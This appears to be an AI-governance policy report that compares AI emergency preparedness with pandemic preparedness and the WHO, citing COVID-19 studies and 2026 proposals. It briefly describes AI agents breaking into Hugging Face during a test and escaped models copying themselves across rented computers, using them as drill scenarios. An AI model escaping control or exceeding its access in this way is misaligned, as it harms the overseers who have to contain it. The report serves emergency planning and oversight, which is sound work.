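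The registry would therefore reward good plans, for instance with lighter regulation, access to public computing or the right to bid for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. But this could encourage them to write vague triggers, and the early signs of an AI emergency may be ambiguous anyway. An independent panel would choose the scenarios and set the standard for judging the plans, so the registry's effectiveness would depend heavily on the panel's willingness to reject vague ones. Mengesha accepts that the registry couldn't guarantee anything without strong institutions, but defends it as better than no coordination.

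### What governments had in place by late 2026

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the first US federal exercise for AI security incidents in June 2024, bringing together more than 50 experts from government and industry in Virginia. It ran a second exercise that September and published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. The exercises dealt with attacks on AI systems and similar security failures, which are much closer to the agency's usual work than an AI that resists shutdown.

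The United Kingdom's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate group challenged the findings. Because the national risk register treats AI as a slow, chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues regard the assessment as the only current way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency. No department is responsible for working out what such an emergency would require. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for how AI might have changed the world by 2030, but they focus more on the possible futures than on what officials would do in them.

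In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download and run, spread through technology companies and local governments in China. National agencies warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data, and regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The response was quick, but it relied on the state's authority over its own organisations, and recalling every private copy would have been much harder.

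California and the European Union now receive incident reports from AI developers. Mengesha and colleagues object that such reporting rules assume the recipient can trace an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but do not specify how.

### Stockpiles, drills and emergencies that last hours

A health ministry can store antiviral drugs for years because influenza viruses have enough in common. There is no equivalent drug for a misbehaving AI system, and a software fix for one model may be useless for the next. Still, a government could keep several useful things ready:

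- offline backups and spare computers for hospitals, power companies and other essential services
- telephones or radios that work if an attack disables the usual networks
- contracts with experts who already have security clearance
- draft legal orders for suspending a model or a cloud account
- ordinary medical supplies, in case somebody uses AI to develop a pathogen

Drills are cheaper, and a good scenario for one would be the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The drill could begin with a call from Hugging Face at two in the morning. Officials would have to find someone at OpenAI with the authority to stop the test, decide which agency leads, and establish whether the agents had copied anything elsewhere. They would quickly find out which phone numbers were out of date. They would learn less about how a more capable AI would react to being cut off,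 because the people playing the AI can only guess.

The hardest exercises would have short deadlines. Suppose an escaped model needs 12 hours to copy itself to rented computers in several countries. The company takes 30 minutes to confirm the alarm, officials take two hours to reach someone with authority, and cloud companies take three hours to find and close the accounts. The response succeeds in five and a half hours, but it would fail if officials waited until the next morning to assemble their experts. These times are invented, but planners could replace them with times measured in a drill.

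Several of the proposals would be too slow for such an event. Monthly interviews with employees might reveal that a company had become reckless, but they wouldn't catch an escape in progress. The copying could finish before New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, or even California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. The 48-hour plan from Wasil and colleagues is more likely to work in their own scenario, where control slips away over days or months, if someone notices early. Once a thief has the weights, even a response within minutes may be too late. But a pathogen designed with AI would still take days or weeks to spread, so health agencies would have time to use their normal plans.

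In the fastest emergencies, someone needs permission to act without waiting for a meeting. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and cloud companies could suspend suspicious accounts under rules agreed in advance. A false alarm might shut down a hospital's booking system or a bank's payments, so the rules would have to specify which services were exempt and who could restore suspended accounts. An attacker or an escaped AI would then have a reason to hide among the exempt services.

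## How well pandemic preparedness worked in COVID-19

Whether pandemic plans are a good model for AI depends partly on how well they worked in a pandemic. Two scoring systems rated countries' preparedness before COVID-19 or soon after it began, and researchers have since compared the scores with infections and deaths.

### Scoring a country's preparedness

The better-known system, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, rates 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first two editions in 2019 and 2021. The 2021 edition has 171 questions in six categories. Five cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick and keeping international commitments. The sixth, "risk environment", covers background conditions such as how well the government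 works and how unequal the country is. The scorers use only public information, so a country can earn points for a plan that its officials have never tried to use.

The WHO's Joint External Evaluation began after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16. More than 100 countries have volunteered for the evaluation, in which outside experts work with a country's officials to score the capacities that the International Health Regulations require. The WHO designed the evaluations to help each country find its gaps, not to rank countries or predict deaths.

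### Better prepared, with more reported deaths

One of the first comparisons, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher preparedness scores had slightly more COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlations were 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the WHO's Joint External Evaluations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* found that the index did not predict responses among the mostly rich members of the OECD. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to check the index concluded that it had failed.

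These comparisons had two serious problems. Well-prepared countries record a larger share of their deaths, and they tend to have older populations, which were much more vulnerable to COVID-19. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries reported about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent.

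| | Country A: well prepared, older | Country B: poorly prepared, younger |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million | 900 | 90 |
| Share of deaths reported | 75% | 9% |
| Actual deaths per million | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths per million expected for a population of that age | 1,500 | 500 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Researchers who correct for unreported deaths and for age find that A did better than expected and B lost twice as many people as expected. Reported deaths alone make A look ten times worse than B.

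The result also depends on the date of the comparison. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) looked at the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). The reversal may have happened because the first wave hit western Europe hardest, while the worst waves in eastern Europe came later. Unrecorded deaths probably don't explain it, since these countries all keep fairly good death records.

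### After correcting for age and missing deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied both corrections to 183 countries. To avoid relying on reported COVID-19 deaths, they used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal. The estimates for 2020 and 2021 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. They then calculated a ratio like the one in the table's last row:

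ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × number of people in that group)

Before the age correction, higher GHS Index scores were associated with slightly more deaths, though this could easily have been chance. After the correction, they were associated with fewer deaths (−0.39). Among countries with similar incomes, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio about 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. The United States was an exception, with the highest score in the world but a higher ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries.

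The result also depends on who estimated the deaths. When the researchers replaced IHME's figures with estimates from the WHO or The Economist, the relationship with the overall score disappeared. IHME's estimates for low-scoring countries are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries register few of their deaths, so all three organisations use statistical models to fill the gaps. The researchers suspect that the WHO and The Economist rely too heavily on reported deaths, which would understate deaths in poorly prepared countries. They may be right, but a model may estimate missing deaths partly from a country's general conditions, which also affect its preparedness score, so some of the relationship could come from the model.

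Three of the eight authors worked for NTI, which helps produce the index. They did, however, publish the result that weakens their own conclusion.

The later study by Ledesma and colleagues also used IHME's estimates and looked at the months before vaccines were widely available. After both corrections, a 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with an age-adjusted death rate about 16 per cent lower in the first 100 days after a country's first reported case. Over 300 days, the difference was about 10 per cent and only borderline significant. Preparedness may have helped most at the start, when it was an advantage to have laboratories that could already test for a new virus.

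In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues compared deaths from 2020 onwards with each country's earlier trend. They mostly avoided the problem of missing records by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death counts from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the index mainly reflects how wealthy and well run a country is. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so the study doesn't show that preparedness is useless. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where better preparation might make the biggest difference.

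A briefing from New Zealand's PHCC reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in islands. Islands can close their borders more easily, and a government's willingness to do so may matter more than the country's score.

The risk environment was the category most strongly related to lower mortality in both the 2023 study and the one by Jang and colleagues. It was also the only category associated with fewer deaths under all three death estimates that Ledesma and colleagues used. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy pandemic institutions, because the risk environment is the category that has the least to do with outbreak plans, laboratories or drills. A competent government would probably handle many other emergencies better too.

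### The study that pointed to trust

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) reached a more discouraging conclusion about the scores in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a Lancet study of 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of them died. They adjusted infections for season, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses. They adjusted deaths among infected people for age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and several other factors.

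Neither the GHS Index nor the WHO's evaluations had a meaningful relationship with countries' adjusted rates of infection or death, and neither did any of their components, including the risk environment. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low adjusted rates of both.

Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have reduced infections worldwide by 40 per cent, and raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level might have reduced them by 13 per cent. Trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, perhaps because people were more willing to follow official advice.

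The link between trust and lower infection rates may not be causal. Researchers collected some of the trust data during the pandemic, so a successful response could have raised trust as well as resulted from it. Low trust between people also tends to go with inequality and corruption, which could affect infections in other ways. Trust had no clear relationship with the share of infected people who died, and the study's basic adjustments left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections between countries unexplained.

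Ledesma and colleagues used the same IHME death estimates as Bollyky and colleagues, so the estimates can't explain why their findings disagree. The choice of outcome may explain part of the disagreement. If preparedness slightly reduced both infections and the share of infected people who died, each effect could be too small to detect on its own, but their combined effect on total deaths could be detectable. Bollyky and colleagues also removed the effect of income before they tested the scores. Rich countries tend to be better prepared, so removing the effect of income can also remove some of the effect of preparedness.

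Pandemic preparedness probably helped a little against COVID-19, especially early on. But the evidence for this is much weaker than a government would want before copying the system, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects of good preparation from those of governing well in general.

### Britain's plan for influenza

The 2019 GHS Index ranked the United Kingdom second in the world. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the country had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

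The British government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for influenza. Officials had wrongly assumed that it would work for other diseases. The Inquiry also found that officials had concentrated on coping with the effects of a pandemic and paid too little attention to stopping its spread. Britain therefore had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. Ministers largely abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

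Some of the warnings had come from the government's own exercises. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The Inquiry found that governments had failed to act on enough of the lessons of such exercises. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then took staff away from pandemic work.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, outside experts to challenge official assumptions, and an independent statutory body to check on preparedness. It also called for a simpler system, because responsibility was spread across so many committees and agencies that it was hard to tell who was in charge.

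### How fast countries deal with real outbreaks

Another way to measure preparedness is to time what officials do in actual outbreaks. Under the 7-1-7 target, which the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives promotes, a country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days after it emerges, notify the responsible authorities within one day of detecting it, and complete the first response measures within another seven. These measures include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and beginning to treat patients.

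Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials detected 54 per cent of the events on time, reported 71 per cent on time and completed the early response on time for 49 per cent. Only 11 of the 41 events, or 27 per cent, met all three parts of the target.

A health ministry can use this kind of result immediately. If detection is slow, it can train clinic staff to recognise unusual cases, and if notification is slow, it can find out who delayed the report. But the study covers only five countries and doesn't show how many deaths faster action prevents. Officials also have to work out afterwards when an outbreak began, and the data exclude outbreaks that nobody noticed.

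COVID-19 showed that early detection isn't enough if health authorities hesitate. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia in December 2019. Sharma and colleagues recount that by mid-January, evidence was mounting that people were infecting each other, but many health authorities waited for proof. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan acted faster on the same incomplete evidence.

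AI agencies could measure response times in real incidents in the same way. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, they could record when the AI agents got in, when a person noticed, when the company told the government and when somebody cut off the agents' access.

### Panic and neglect

Funding for preparedness tends to arrive after a disaster, when people are frightened, and disappear as they lose interest. Sharma and colleagues say this cycle of panic and neglect happens because governments underestimate the risk, budgets are tight, much of the benefit goes to other countries, and it is hard to prepare for a threat that is still hypothetical. After COVID-19, many people were also tired of health measures or actively opposed to them.

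Elections give governments a reason to neglect pandemic preparedness. Sharma and colleagues cite modelling that puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at about 20 per cent over ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a government has about a 91 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term before one happens. It would pay for the preparations, but a later government would probably get the credit.

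In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that an adequate global pandemic preparedness system would cost about $31 billion a year, including at least $10 billion a year in extra international funding. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund that year to help poorer countries prepare, and by the end of 2024 it had awarded $885 million. IHME estimates that international aid for health of all kinds fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025. Some decline was likely because much of the 2021 money paid for the response to COVID-19, but the 2025 total was the lowest in more than a decade.

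The GHS Index's *2026 Africa Health Security Index* (2026) warns that the world is again entering a period of neglect, but it also reports that the average African preparedness score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5. Budget cuts may take a few years to lower the score, because a laboratory that opened with emergency money may still count towards it after its budget has shrunk.

AI funding could follow the same cycle, even though there has been no AI catastrophe. A government might fund an emergency office after a frightening incident, and the next government might leave it without staff after a quiet year or two, as happened with the White House pandemic office.

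### Why such a large crisis changed so little

Some researchers hope that an AI crisis would at least push governments to cooperate. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules for AI may be impossible until the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore. They want governments to be ready to use a crisis, though they stress that they don't want one to happen. They cite COVID-19 as a crisis that governments failed to use.

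They compare the pandemic with the financial crisis of 2007–08, which hit all the major economies at once. Experts broadly understood how the crisis was spreading, and central banks already had the powers and staff to respond. Within a few years, governments had agreed on tougher rules for banks. In the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and countries competed for vaccines. The WHO was already weak and couldn't make anyone cooperate.

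Wilkinson and colleagues draw several lessons for AI. Governments should decide which AI risks are unacceptable and draft agreements in advance, in separate parts that they can adapt to the crisis. They should give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and the money to perform it. Engineers need working ways to shut down or repair a dangerous model, and rival governments need private channels to communicate. Companies hold most of the relevant information and should share more of it before anything goes wrong. Officials should also prepare to explain a crisis clearly, so that false information doesn't spread.

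The case for drafting early is persuasive, partly because public attention fades quickly. The paper notes that an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. But a draft can't create agreement, and the conditions that helped after the financial crisis may be missing in an AI crisis. If an American company lost control of a model, the situation would look more like COVID-19 than a banking crisis, because China would have an obvious country to blame and the company would hold most of the evidence about the cause. The paper also relies on only three main cases, chosen partly because they differ, so it can suggest but not establish which conditions matter.

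The evidence on preparedness scores is even harder to apply to AI because it comes from a single disease. Bollyky and colleagues point out that laboratories and other capabilities that made no visible difference against COVID-19 could still prove important against another disease, and an AI emergency might not involve a disease at all. Trust between citizens may have helped during COVID-19 because millions of people had to change their behaviour for months. If an AI system were copying itself across rented computers, the response might depend on whether a few dozen engineers and officials trusted each other enough to share what they knew within an hour.

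## A World Health Organization for AI

People trying to stop an AI system from copying itself from one country to another would do better if they already had an organisation through which to warn each other. The WHO fills this role for disease. Nearly every government belongs to it, and together they set its budget and elect its Director-General.

The WHO does most of its work between emergencies. Its staff gather outbreak reports, write treatment guidelines, help poorer countries run laboratories, and check the quality of vaccines that UN agencies buy. It can't inspect or fine its members, or order them to open or close a border. It can still raise an international alarm, and an AI body with equally little power could in principle do the same.

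### How the WHO raises the alarm

A public health emergency of international concern is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. When the Director-General thinks an event might qualify, he convenes a committee of outside experts and hears from the affected country. The committee advises, and he decides. For COVID-19 the main steps were these:

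- **31 December 2019:** WHO staff noticed public reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan.
- **1 January 2020:** The WHO asked China to verify the reports.
- **3 January:** Chinese officials replied. The IHR allow 24 hours for a first reply.
- **22–23 January:** The emergency committee met and could not agree, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, held off.
- **30 January:** The committee met again and advised him to declare an emergency, which he did that day. China had more than 7,000 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had fewer than 100 between them.
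- **5 May 2023:** Tedros ended the emergency on the committee's advice.

A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. On January 30, 2020, he advised governments to prepare to find cases and trace contacts, and advised against restricting travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Many governments did little to find cases until their hospitals began to fill in March.

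Tedros got far more attention on 11 March, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word then had no legal meaning in the IHR. It has had one since September 2025, when amendments that governments agreed in 2024 came into force. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency" if an infectious disease that already counts as an international emergency meets four further conditions:

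1. It is spreading widely to and within several countries.
2. It is more than their health systems can cope with.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
4. It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Under the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing public health emergency of international concern. The disease must require rapid, coordinated international action, and it must be causing, or be at high risk of causing, wide international spread, overwhelmed health systems, and substantial social and economic disruption. Because a high risk of those three effects is enough, he doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill. The new level is meant to prompt closer cooperation, but governments can ignore its recommendations as easily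 as those issued under the existing level.

### What 101 statements reveal about the criteria

Evidence on whether the committees apply the criteria consistently comes from *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat et al., 2025), a review of all 101 statements that emergency committees issued from April 2009 to November 2023. The statements cover ten outbreaks, seven of which the WHO declared emergencies.

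The WHO's reasons for declaring or not declaring an emergency have varied. In 2009 it declared one over H1N1 flu at its emergency committee's first meeting, before it had raised its own warning scale to the level for sustained spread between people. A few years later another committee advised against declaring one over MERS, partly because nobody had established that it was spreading between people. For Zika in 2016, the WHO counted "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason to declare one.

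During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee advised against a declaration three times, even after it accepted that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread. It changed its mind a month later, after a case in Goma, a city of two million people. Members also wanted the world "to take notice and redouble our efforts". Attracting attention isn't one of the criteria for a declaration, but a later committee gave it as a reason to keep the COVID-19 emergency in force.

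The committees have since become more open. Their statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards. In 2022 the mpox committee became the first to discuss all three parts of the definition properly, and it initially concluded that mpox did not qualify. Tedros declared an emergency anyway that July, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration.

Hemmat et al. used only published statements, so some committees may have reasoned more carefully in private. One researcher did all the coding, which also leaves room for error. Still, the contradictions are plain enough in the committees' own words. The researchers want a standard interpretation of each criterion and public rules on how the committees vote. They welcome the term "pandemic emergency" because ordinary people understand it, but they worry that its test of wide geographical spread overlaps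 with the older test of international spread. If the WHO doesn't explain the difference, it could end up with two inconsistent alerts.

### Members' money and the American withdrawal

Compulsory dues have long covered less than a fifth of the WHO's budget. Governments and foundations give the rest voluntarily, mostly for purposes they choose, so the WHO can have plenty of money for one disease but too little to watch for new ones.

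The United States was the WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration soon told its disease control agency to stop working with the WHO. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Other members agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, but the WHO still had to cut its proposed budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. It planned to shrink its staff by almost a quarter by the middle of 2026.

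When a large Ebola outbreak struck the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, the WHO had less money and fewer staff than before, and its former largest donor was no longer a member. The WHO kept working, but an AI body would be even more vulnerable to losing a major member. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so if either government withdrew, the body would lose much of its evidence as well as that government's funding.

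### Who wants an AI version, and which parts

Proposals for a global AI agency tend to favour models other than public health. The Economist's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* names three preferred templates: the UN's civil aviation body, which mainly sets standards; the physics laboratory CERN; and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. People who do mention health usually mention another field as well. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, cites both the WHO and the atomic agency as precedents for a dedicated AI organisation. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons watchdog, pair infectious diseases with nuclear weapons in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026).

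The proposals are easier to compare by function than by the agency they cite. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a body to serve the shared-science function, so that governments that disagree about what to do could at least work from the same facts. They presented it as a step the world could agree on immediately and would need before it could regulate AI more seriously.

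*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) proposes something closer to an alarm. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". States could then meet before anyone had been hurt. Verification would go beyond what the WHO can do without a country's invitation. Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call in September 2026, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not.

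Poorer countries have a particular interest in technical help. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed a global fund to help countries build AI expertise, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips. A government without computing power or trained testers can't easily check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in its own languages, whereas a health ministry without a good laboratory can send a sample abroad.

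By December 2026, governments had built parts of such a system:

| Function | The WHO's version | What existed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Expert groups and common disease data | A UN scientific panel |
| Reports of incidents | Governments notify the WHO | Developers report to regulators in the EU and California; no world body receives the reports |
| Alarm | The Director-General can declare an emergency | Nobody had this job |
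| Common testing methods | Laboratory standards and reference materials | A network of national AI institutes that runs joint tests |
| Help for poorer states | Training, supplies and visiting experts | Scattered programmes and a proposed fund |
| Regular meetings | The annual World Health Assembly | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 over American objections. The panel mainly reviews existing research and has no right to demand data from companies. In its preliminary report that July, it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, a two-day meeting in Geneva. Guterres noted that 111 of the participating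 countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. That is a good reason to hold the Dialogue, but a two-day annual meeting can't handle an emergency.

The institutes probably have the most relevant skills. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched their network in November 2024. They have since dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The institutes can work out together how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but no government has authorised them to tell the world that a model has failed.

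In Bridgetown, Guterres tried to connect some of these pieces by calling for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need it. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the panel to build this cooperation (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

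Guterres urged governments to finish the framework within a year, which is very ambitious. According to the UN's news service, the summit formally called on them only to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold them to the deadline. The elements he listed would create a set of standards more than an emergency service, since none of them would make anyone responsible for declaring an AI emergency.

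### Who would declare an AI emergency?

The Secretary-General could come close without a new treaty. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. But the United States and China can each veto any action the Council proposes, and the Secretary-General has no technical staff comparable to the WHO's. The scientific panel has the expertise, but its members are part-time advisers used to writing reports over months.

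A better arrangement might resemble the WHO's, in which one official can decide quickly after hearing from a standing group of experts. The mpox decision is a useful precedent. A committee that needs unanimity will tend to wait, and in a fast emergency somebody has to be able to act while the experts are still divided.

In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under an adapted version of the WHO's definition, an AI Director-General could reasonably have declared an emergency. The development was certainly extraordinary. It put other countries at risk, because an attacker can use the same software flaw anywhere. It also arguably called for a coordinated response, since companies and hospitals worldwide would need to repair their systems before less careful people had similar tools.

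A WHO for AI would have had little time to act. The WHO declared an emergency 30 days after the first signal of COVID-19. At the same pace, the AI body would have declared one just after Astra's public release. If it had waited for OpenAI's firm conclusion, it would have had only two days before the release.

Triggers agreed in advance would help. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments define beforehand the conditions for using emergency powers at home, subject to democratic accountability, and the 22 leaders' "capability thresholds" would do something similar between countries. But an international body that relied on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold would let OpenAI decide when to sound the alarm. The body would need its own tests first, so the slow work on standards probably has to come before an alarm system.

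An AI committee would also have different evidence from a health committee. Laboratories in several countries can test for the same virus, but the most important evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own tests. An outside expert could have questioned the results but would have needed access to the model to repeat them. A committee might have to accept a higher risk of being wrong, as the Zika committee did when it counted ignorance as a reason for concern.

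After a declaration, the body's requests would depend on the danger. For a model like Astra, it could ask software companies to fix particular flaws, hospitals and power companies to install the repairs, and other developers to check whether their own models had the same abilities. It could also ask the developer to delay the release. For a model that had escaped, it could ask cloud companies everywhere to look for copies of it.

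Governments would need a way to act on this advice. In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency. She wants this to be a condition of sale. A small country could then protect its banks without waiting for the company or for Washington. It would need to know when to use the switch, and an international alarm could provide that signal. The switch would not stop a hacker abroad from using the same model to attack those banks.

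False alarms would do harm. The 2009 flu proved mild for most people, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. Declaring an AI emergency over one company's product could also wipe out its sales, which would give rival governments a reason to push for a declaration. Clear and consistent criteria would therefore matter even more than they do in health. A lower level of alert, for a dangerous ability that has not yet caused harm, would let the body warn governments without claiming that disaster was under way. The COVID-19 committee had no such intermediate option and complained that the WHO's choice was "restrictive and binary".

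### If the United States and China stay out

One objection is that the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, would never submit to such a body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming technology cliques and said every country should be free to choose its own AI.

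Wilkinson and colleagues think both positions reflect lasting interests. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from an international agreement that restrains them. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. It is open to global bodies in principle, though, and in July 2025 it proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

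The US and Chinese governments have preferred to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with a round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They use different names for the subject, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither government defined an incident in the wording that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. In a crisis between the two countries, this channel could be more useful than any UN body, but it would help countries such as Kenya or Brazil only if one of the two governments passed on the warning.

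Defenders of a WHO for AI can reply that the WHO never had enforcement powers either. Its warnings are useful because they reach people who can protect themselves. If an AI body announced that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, a hospital in Nairobi could fix its systems whether or not the US government recognised the announcement.

Standards can also spread without a treaty if buyers insist on them. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Under such a condition, an American developer that wanted European customers might submit to common tests even if its government joined no agreement. But refusing market access is a form of enforcement, and the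 countries that tried it would have to withstand American pressure to stop.

The reply is much weaker for loss of control. An alarm body can only warn about what it knows, and a model that escaped its developers' control would most likely do so inside an American or Chinese company, where outsiders might see no sign of it for weeks. Governments abroad could do little more than protest about a dangerous system still running in a Californian data centre.

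It would therefore make sense for willing countries to start by running a small alarm office for misuse and cyberattacks, and to let companies report to it directly. Some AI company leaders already say they want international rules. At the September meeting, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked governments for common standards on testing, loss of control and misuse, and Sam Altman also called for safeguards. Their companies could begin by sending the office a copy of any incident report they must already file with California, unless the American government stopped them on security grounds.

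## How the 2024 health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement were made

A few willing countries could open an AI alarm office on their own, but giving nearly every government the same duties takes international law. After COVID-19, the WHO's members tried to make such law in two ways at once, by amending the International Health Regulations (IHR) and by negotiating a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. The amendments now bind most of the world. As of December 2026, the treaty is not yet open for signature, so no country is bound by it.

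### Objecting by a deadline, or agreeing to join

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, can make binding rules in two ways. Under Article 21 of the WHO's constitution, it can adopt regulations, which bind every member that doesn't object in time. Under Article 19, it can adopt a treaty, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as the South Centre (2025), a research body for developing countries, explains. Ratifying a treaty means formally consenting to it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament first.

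The choice between a regulation and a treaty matters because many governments will do nothing. Suppose that 40 of 196 countries actively support a new rule, 11 reject it and the other 145 take no action (the 40 is invented). A regulation would bind the 185 countries that did not reject it. A treaty would bind at most the 40 supporters, or no countries at all if it needed 60 ratifications to take effect.

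The WHO formally notified governments of the text of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024. Governments then had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or register reservations about some of them. Later objections would have had no effect. The amendments came into force two months after the deadline. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, Britain used the ten months to review what the changes would mean domestically and accepted them all.

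Until 2022, governments had 18 months to object to an amendment, and it took effect after 24 months. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter timetable adopted that year, so they kept the old one and had until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 amendments.

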